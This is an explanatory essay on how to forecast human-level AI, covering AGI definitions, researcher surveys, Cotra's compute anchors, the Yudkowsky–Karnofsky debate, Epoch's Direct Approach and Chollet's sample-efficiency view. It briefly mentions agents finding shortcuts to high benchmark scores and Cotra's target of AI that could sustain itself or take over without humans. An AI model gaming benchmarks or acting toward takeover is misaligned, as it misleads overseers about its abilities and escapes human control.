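# Measurable thresholds for human-level AI, and whether they can replace compute-based forecasts

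## What a forecast of human-level AI needs

Human-level AI is AI that can do what people can do across the range of cognitive tasks. Writers who want to stress its generality usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have tried to date its arrival by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, estimating how much computing power it will take, and extending trends in what AI systems can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They found that the estimated arrival dates from surveys, markets and compute models had all moved earlier over about five years, and that nobody can check any of the methods against an outcome because human-level AI has not arrived yet.

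A forecast date for human-level AI has four parts. The first is a target, the event that the date refers to. The second is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, since nobody can observe "human-level" directly. The third is a threshold, the value of that quantity at which the target counts as reached. The fourth is a method for projecting when the quantity will reach the threshold.

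### Half a forecast from compute, half from a test

Most existing proposals are strong on either the threshold or the projection and weak on the other. One example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, but writers often confuse the two.) According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

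As a hypothetical example, suppose the largest training run so far took $10^{27}$ FLOP, and a forecaster believes that human-level AI needs $10^{30}$. At fivefold growth a year, the thousandfold gap closes in $\log 1000 / \log 5 \approx 4.3$ years. Fourfold or sixfold growth changes the answer only to 5.0 or 3.9 years. But if the true requirement is $10^{36}$, closing the gap takes almost 13 years at fivefold growth, and the growth trend doesn't help the forecaster choose between the two requirements. The forecaster can therefore project compute growth fairly well but has to guess the threshold. One common basis for the guess is the computing capacity of the brain, which Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" method uses along with other biological quantities. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude.

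A capability test has the opposite problem, because it provides a threshold but no way to predict when AI will reach it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of questions across 57 subjects that appeared in 2020. Human experts score around 90% on it, so forecasters had a threshold from the start. But the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, and forecasters in 2020 had little basis for predicting whether the other 47 points would take three years or thirty. GPT-4 reached 86.4% about three years later, in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. The field calls this saturation, which means that scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another. Although GPT-4 scored within four points of the experts, hardly anyone thought it was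 that close to human-level AI.

Test scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that sets what it can remember and which tools it can use. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tries to address this by running systems through one common harness on nine benchmarks. Its designers were responding to large differences in cost and supporting software between agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and to agents' tendency to find shortcuts to a high score. Without a common harness, scores may rise from one point on a trend line to the next only because the software around the model improved.

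### The competing targets

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most quoted definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter does not specify how much "most" is, which tasks count, or whether they include physical work such as plumbing. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a newer set of principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is less concerned with AGI.

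Such vague wording leads to arguments that no evidence can settle. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, recounts one about Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. The policy writer Dean Ball held that the model was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra applied the same eleven-word definition and disagreed, because the model could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. In September 2026 Insider.gr, relaying Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new model Astra might open the AGI era. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) summarises a Cybernews poll of October 2026 in which 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists. The pollsters had defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as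 well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Only 103 people took part, so the percentage is rough, but an event that about a fifth of respondents think has already happened is a poor target for a forecast.

Academic surveys use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues took part in the survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

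Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2116.

That is a gap of 69 years between two descriptions of what looks like the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Perhaps respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". Perhaps the occupations milestone seemed further off because respondents had just considered particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher), or perhaps they thought about adoption despite the instruction. Even the HLMI forecast depended heavily on the form of the question. People who gave a year for each probability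 put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

The gap appears in both the first and the latest rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first, put full automation 122 years away and HLMI at 2061. For the latest round, answered in December 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The HLMI date therefore moved 19 years earlier over a period that includes the whole rise of large language models. That shift is much smaller than the 56-year difference in the latest round between the forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations".

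Even careful readers confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues at one point attribute to this survey a definition from an older one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires a machine only to do most professions as well as a typical human. This survey's own definition is far more demanding because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Sarma and colleagues also treat full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a requirement the survey's instructions expressly exclude. They disclose that language models drafted most of their review's text, so the original surveys are a safer source for definitions.

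The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and if so expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on resolved questions, said 2047. The thresholds are numerical, but the panel's majority opinion determines whether a system has met them. A footnote also paraphrases the target as beating "top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

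Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effect. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this as, for example, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An effect can lag far behind the ability that produces it, and Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, firms put it to use, and society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, though software spreads faster than motors did. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts ability and use separately.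 It gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and separate odds for the "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of them.

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a long list of skills is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer with enough training data can train a system to perform almost any one of them.

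The same system could meet some of these targets and miss others. A hypothetical system on sale today might do every desk job better than nine professionals in ten, but cost three times as much as the people it would replace, have no body, and have needed an enormous quantity of data for each skill. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's numerical criteria. It would not be HLMI, because it costs more than human workers and cannot wire a house. Whether it would satisfy OpenAI's Charter depends on how much of the world's valuable work is done at desks. It would be transformative only if the economy changed, which might not happen at that price. On Chollet's view, its abilities would be weak evidence of intelligence, because it needed so much data to acquire them.

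### Five questions for any proposal

No standard checklist exists for judging a proposed threshold. The five questions below are a working list derived from the parts of a forecast, and none of the authors above uses it.

1. Can anyone measure the quantity today?
2. Did the proposer fix the value beforehand?
3. Does passing imply human-level AI?
4. Would human-level AI be sure to pass?
5. Can anyone project the quantity's path?

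The answer to the first question can be no even when a threshold is precisely worded. Nobody has compared an AI system with the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, and doing so would be a huge undertaking. The threshold for transformative AI is worse in this respect, because the growth figures that would confirm it only become available afterwards.

The second question is there because people move thresholds to get the conclusion they want. Someone who sets a threshold after seeing the scores can place it just below or just above them. The dispute over Opus 4.5 was possible because the Charter gives no numerical threshold.

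Questions three and four test for different faults, though they are easy to confuse. A threshold fails the third when a system can pass it and still lack much of what people can do. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analogue clocks got them right 50.1% of the time. Anyone who had used an Olympiad gold as the threshold would have had to declare that human-level AI had arrived.

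A threshold fails question four if human-level AI could arrive without meeting it. Cotra's own preferred target has this weakness. In Planned Obsolescence she proposes to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems with enough robots, chip factories and power plants to keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Any such population would easily pass question three. But human-level AI might exist for years while people still ran the power stations, so a forecast of self-sufficiency would date it too late. Cotra considers the target's dependence on deployment a good feature, because she wants to know when AI could take over the world and expects companies to automate their own supply chain quickly once they can. That seems fair for her purpose, but it makes the target too demanding as a threshold for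 human-level AI.

The first and third questions are also in tension. Prediction markets need verifiable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues point out that writing such criteria narrows the target. A narrower target is easier to meet, so the market's date is probably too early for the broader capability that most people mean by AGI. Much of the dispute over measurable thresholds is about how much breadth a threshold has to give up to be verifiable.

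Training compute is well ahead on the fifth question. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends "high" for robustness and specific predicted dates "low", though their ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. Compute does less well on the other questions. Outsiders can estimate it, but developers often keep the true figures private. A large enough training run does not guarantee human-level ability, and a smaller run with better algorithms might get there first, so compute fails both questions three and four. To answer question two, the forecaster must name the number of FLOP at which human-level AI becomes likely, with no example of such a system to base the number on.

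## The case for forecasting from compute

Long before large language models existed, forecasters used computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He extrapolated the growth of supercomputers and expected machines of that speed, and human-level AI with them, around 2010. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second and expected a thousand-dollar computer to match it in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) recounts both forecasts in a long critique of the whole approach. By his account, the hardware had arrived by 2008, but nobody knew how to build human-level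 AI with it.

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to produce one. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters over enormous quantities of data, which takes far more computation than running the finished model for a while. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

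### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's main calculation starts from the speed of the brain, which she put at about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, and from that ratio she estimated that the model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Bigger networks need more training data, so the parameter count in turn gives an estimate of the data. Put together:

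$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation per "subjective second", a second of experience at human pace. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples the model needs. She based $\alpha \approx 0.8$ on theory and measurements of existing networks, so the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

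The remaining term, $H$, is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets a useful signal about whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets this signal immediately, while a model learning to run a company might wait months. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. She split the range into three hypotheses, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

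The short-horizon hypothesis has a median of $10^{31}$ FLOP. Dividing that by $10^{16}$ FLOP per second and 32 seconds per example gives about $3 \times 10^{13}$ examples, or some 30 million years of experience. Lengthening each example from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the compute by about a million, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon figure and the long-horizon figure of $10^{38}$.

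She added three cruder anchors. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's $10^{15}$ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (about 32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity, to get $10^{24}$ FLOP. She then raised the median about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes.

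The evolution anchor covers the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, performing $10^4$ FLOP per second, and that $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time. She multiplied these by $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution to get $10^{41}$ FLOP. Secondary accounts give other figures, some as high as $10^{45}$. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-like speed but replaced the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of the human genome, on the theory that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains.

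| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, genome-sized parameter count | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours to days per example | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
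| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, months to years per example | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements, but some of her reasons for them rest on evidence. Training AlphaStar had taken about $10^{23}$ FLOP and cost roughly a million dollars. If that much computation could produce a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already, so she set the probability of any requirement below $10^{23}$ FLOP to zero and lowered the probability of requirements between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$.

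She checked the genome anchor against a smaller case. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if genome size set the data requirement, a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do should have cost only about $2.25 million to train. Several groups had tried to build such a model and none had succeeded, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

### When somebody can afford it

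The second half of the forecast needs three projections. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a training run costs a billion dollars in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, down to a floor. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by roughly two and a half each year from 2025 on. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

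Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the output as a 10% chance that transformative AI becomes affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 10% probability on "none of these" counts as no transformative AI this century.

Cotra put most of her effort into the first half of the forecast, the compute requirements. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for them spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, while she spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* shows that its superforecasters differed substantially from her on all three inputs.

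### Why a loose bound is still useful

Forecasting from compute is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on a test of intelligence. Two people who disagree about whether a model counts as AGI can still agree on how many operations went into training it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. A forecaster who accepts that can ask when compute, which has a long record of steady growth, will reach a certain level, instead of asking when machines will gain some vaguely defined ability.

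An obvious objection to these forecasts is that nobody knows how large the training run must be. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors but still finds them useful. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the result as a limit rather than a best guess. Suppose that training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, and that somebody will be able to afford it in 2052. By then, somebody will have done so or found a cheaper method. An unforeseen discovery can therefore bring the date forward but cannot push it back, so a forecaster can set a rough latest date without knowing much about how AI will develop. Karnofsky calls it a *soft* upper bound because brute force might not work at all.

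Compute might also not be the bottleneck. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chances for a near date such as 2025, because data, testing and regulatory approval could all lag behind affordable hardware. She expected it to understate them for a distant date such as 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found another route. A commenter on Karnofsky's later reply to Yudkowsky thought that the data problem deserved far more weight. People had already written the text that GPT-3 needed, this commenter argued, but nobody knows what data would teach a machine everything else. Another commenter answered that companies can buy data. A company that spends ten billion dollars on a training run could spend one billion on hiring 2,000 professionals to build training tasks, at 100,000 dollars a year each for five years. That works for skills that professionals can demonstrate or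 grade, but it is less convincing for a skill such as running a company over a decade, where the outcomes are slow and rare.

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach fails, whichever biological quantity the forecaster picks. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is the hardware available each year, which forecasters can graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which grows at a rate nobody can graph. The third is how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which he thinks we know almost nothing. AGI arrives when the available hardware, which is rising, reaches the amount required, which falls as knowledge grows. A forecaster who can graph only the available hardware can't predict when that will happen. In his view, biology supplies just one data point, the computation that evolution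 needed, and evolution's methods are nothing like an engineer's.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that Cotra never assumed that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. If knowledge grows faster than she projected, AGI will arrive before the bound, which will still hold. He also doubted that a completely new approach would take over as soon as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

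Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about whether the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky had expected the upper-bound argument and thought its premise probably false. He guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Progress since then favours Karnofsky, as models descended from GPT-3 have gone well beyond GPT-4. It isn't a clean test, though, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about the plain design, and developers have since added further kinds of training and let models reason at length before they answer.

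Yudkowsky also objected to representing algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. If better methods halve the required compute every two or three years, then a programmer with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times the hardware should be able to reproduce any result of 2021. That is clearly false, because researchers in 2006 didn't know how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra hardware would not have solved that problem. This is a good objection to effective compute as a description of past progress, but a weaker objection to the upper bound, since a discovery that no amount of hardware could replace would bring AGI closer.

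Yudkowsky's best-known argument is a *reductio* about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once we can supply 20 watts to a computer, because chips and neurons use power so differently. He says they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

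Karnofsky replied that he would take an energy forecast seriously if the facts about energy resembled the facts about computation. AI would have to improve reliably as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and begin to see and to recognise speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation fitted this description and energy did not. Several readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter wrote that Karnofsky assumes human research is heading where evolution went, by the same route or a faster one, and that Yudkowsky denies exactly this. Karnofsky answered that even when two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that the second needs no more computation than the first.

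That defence works for an upper bound, but it doesn't justify the median. The correlation that Karnofsky describes shows that more computation makes AI more capable, but not that AI reaches human-level ability when its computation matches the brain's. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how the anchors can be both worthless and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that the question has "some justice", but answers that the biological estimate tells us very little and that he has other grounds for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

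Finally, Yudkowsky objected to the date itself. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, which fits Platt's law, the half-serious rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, named after the writer Charles Platt. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that her adjustable inputs had ended up giving whatever date sounds reasonable.

Karnofsky questioned how well Platt's law fits. His own median was 40 years away, some people he knew who had read the same report estimated 15 or less, and he thought a trend line through past forecasts would not be close to Platt's. A commenter who ran the regression agreed at first, but after dropping every forecast later than 2100 found a median of 25 years, rather close to the law. Karnofsky's better point was that "a few decades" may simply have been a good answer for the past few decades. If AI arrives around when Yudkowsky himself expects, Moravec's 1988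 guess of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive. Platt's law has since fit forecasts badly. It implies forecasts of about 2056 today, but AI researchers in the latest survey round gave 2042 for HLMI.

### How the forecast has fared

By 2026 a date in the 2050s looked too late even to many who liked the method, and Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error. Part of the explanation is a successor model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, in which AI speeds up AI research. That feedback alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's measurements, and most of his comparison also applies to Cotra's model.

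Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices, so they more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which added to the compute used in each one. With longer runs included, physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as they had expected hardware and algorithms to grow together. Their large error was in algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year when they had expected 1.3 times.

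It helps to see what this does to a forecast. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's distribution was about twelve orders of magnitude higher. At a constant growth rate $g$, covering that distance takes $12 / \log_{10} g$ years:

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 21.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 11.7$$

The arrival date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her projections have growth slowing after 2025. Correcting only the algorithmic figure gives growth of about 8.3-fold a year, which closes the gap in 13 years, so this input accounts for most of the ten-year difference.

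The same arithmetic gives a date for each anchor.

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6× | Year reached at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Growth of 10.7-fold a year can't continue indefinitely, because the size of the economy limits spending, so the later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early. But the faster rate narrows the whole range from 23 years to 12. Critics focused mostly on the strangeness of the anchors, but at the measured rate, changing the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years. At that rate, the lifetime anchor's median date has also already passed without an economic transformation, which fits the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

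Cotra's algorithmic estimate was so low partly because she had little evidence. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow, popular benchmark than on the abilities that matter for transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Without her adjustment, she would still have estimated only about 1.7-fold growth a year, compared with threefold growth, or a halving about every seven and a half months. Most of the error therefore came from the paper she relied on, not her adjustment.

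She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. In an early critique, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Both critics now look right, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

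Yudkowsky's argument holds up better than his prediction about GPT. The serious error was in the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could chart, and the error was in the direction he had predicted. However, Epoch has since quantified that growth, and no new approach has made the measurement meaningless.

Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured rates and got a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches what forecasters currently expect, but that is weak confirmation, since their expectations and the rerun both reflect the same fast progress. The rerun also corrects only the rate of progress, while the amount of compute needed for human-level AI is still a guess.

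The retrospective does try to test the horizon anchors, but its reasoning seems wrong. It treats the short-horizon hypothesis as "ruled out" because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours and AGI has still not arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. She took short horizons seriously partly because a model trained mainly to predict the next word might learn concepts that carry over to longer work. Systems trained mostly on next-word prediction can now work for hours at a stretch, which if anything supports that idea.

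### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch proposed a way to estimate the compute requirement without relying on biology. Their Direct Approach starts from the task a language model is trained on, which is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to each possible token, and its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Some of this loss is unavoidable because human writing is not fully predictable. The remainder, $D$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true probabilities of human text.

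Barnett and Besiroglu turn $D$ into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge about $D$ units of evidence on average. To reach odds of $r$ to 1, the judge needs about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln r}{D}$$

tokens. With $D = 0.02$ and odds of 10 to 1, that is $2.3 / 0.02 \approx 115$ tokens, less than a paragraph. Real people are much worse at this than an ideal judge, so the method multiplies the length by a slowdown factor. If people need 50 times as much text, for instance, the model can pass as human for about 5,750 tokens, or a little over 4,000 words.

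The next step is to convert text length into training compute. Researchers have found that prediction loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Suppose $D$ is proportional to compute raised to the power $-0.15$, which is close to what DeepMind's "Chinchilla" experiments of 2022 imply. Passing as human over a text ten times as long then requires $10^{1/0.15}$, or nearly five million, times as much compute. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, that increase would take about six and a half years.

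The forecaster finally picks a text length that matters, such as the length of a scientific paper. If a reader can't distinguish a model's papers from scientists' papers over their full length, the model can presumably do the work needed to write them. The scaling law gives the compute this requires, and projections of spending, prices and algorithms give the date, as in Cotra's model. With Epoch's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI is 2036, and the probability that it arrives by 2050 is 70%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those defaults extrapolate past trends and are not the considered view of Epoch's staff.

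The result is a capability threshold inside a compute forecast. Cotra had to guess how much computation is equivalent to a human mind, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu specify a level of performance and calculate how much computation it should take. Their threshold resembles the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person, but it also specifies a length of text, and performance can be plotted on a curve leading up to it. Judged by the five questions set out earlier, it improves on Cotra's anchors because the proposer can fix its value beforehand and others can project the path towards it.

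It still depends on a judgement that the right length is that of a paper, rather than an email or a book. Each tenfold increase in length multiplies the compute required by five million, so this choice matters about as much as the choice of horizon did for Cotra.

The calculation also becomes more sensitive to error as models improve. Researchers obtain $D$ by subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable loss from the total loss. If $D$ is 0.02 and the estimate is off by 0.01, the true value could be 0.01 or 0.03, and the ideal judge would need 230 or 77 tokens instead of 115. Longer texts require a smaller $D$, so the same error matters more.

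A system may not need to pass the test to reach human level. It could do excellent science in a style that any reader would recognise as a machine's, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu present the compute figure as an upper bound. Passing may also be insufficient. Prediction loss is an average over all tokens, so it can be low even if a few tokens contain an error that ruins a proof. An ideal judge would catch the error, but the slowdown factor exists because human judges miss things, and a model that writes fluent, empty papers might get past them. Even a perfect imitation of a paper would reproduce only the write-up, and not the laboratory work that makes up most of the research.

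The method fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2023. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, and they use extra computation while the model works on its answer. Both can make a model much more capable without improving its prediction of human text. The criterion also doesn't depend on how much a model had to read to meet it. In the scaling law, processing data is just another use of compute, so a model that learned to write like a scientist from trillions of words passes as well as one that learned from a shelf of textbooks.

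## The case for sample efficiency as the threshold

Language models train on trillions of words, while a person can learn a subject from a shelf of textbooks. This gap motivates a rival threshold based on sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. On this proposal, a system reaches human level when it can learn new skills from about as little experience as a person needs. If a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, a human-level machine should need about 20 hours too. The forecaster doesn't have to guess a number of FLOP or choose a length of text, because the threshold is the amount of experience people need.

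### Why skill is not enough

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) worked out the theory behind this idea. He objected to judging AI by its skill at a chosen task, such as chess or a video game. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. This inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have supplied the skill directly. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the program and the knowledge behind it were of little use beyond similar board games.

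According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. As an example of the second method, he describes a program that stores a huge number of video game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its move. With enough stored situations, it can play any video game superbly, but no amount of data will let it handle situations that aren't close to the stored ones.

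OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, had a milder form of this weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, people well below championship level found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore turned his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency into a formula, which in simplified form is:

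$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\left[\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about each task. Chollet defines most of the other terms through algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Priors and experience are both measured against the shortest program that solves the task at the required level. *Priors* are the share of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training. If a slow learner needs the same information ten times, that information counts ten times.

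*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing after accounting for the learner's initial state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If what worked in training also works in the test, this share is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score however well the system does.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 300 of those bits and takes in 200 bits of experience. Another starts with 100 and takes in 900, many of them repeats. If both reach the same skill and the generalization difficulty is equal, the first learner's score on this task is $(0.1 + 0.9)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 2$ times the second's.

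Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary problem. Chollet presented the definition as a guide to designing tests and said other definitions might be equally valid. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), controls for priors by using puzzles that assume only what infants seem to know about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

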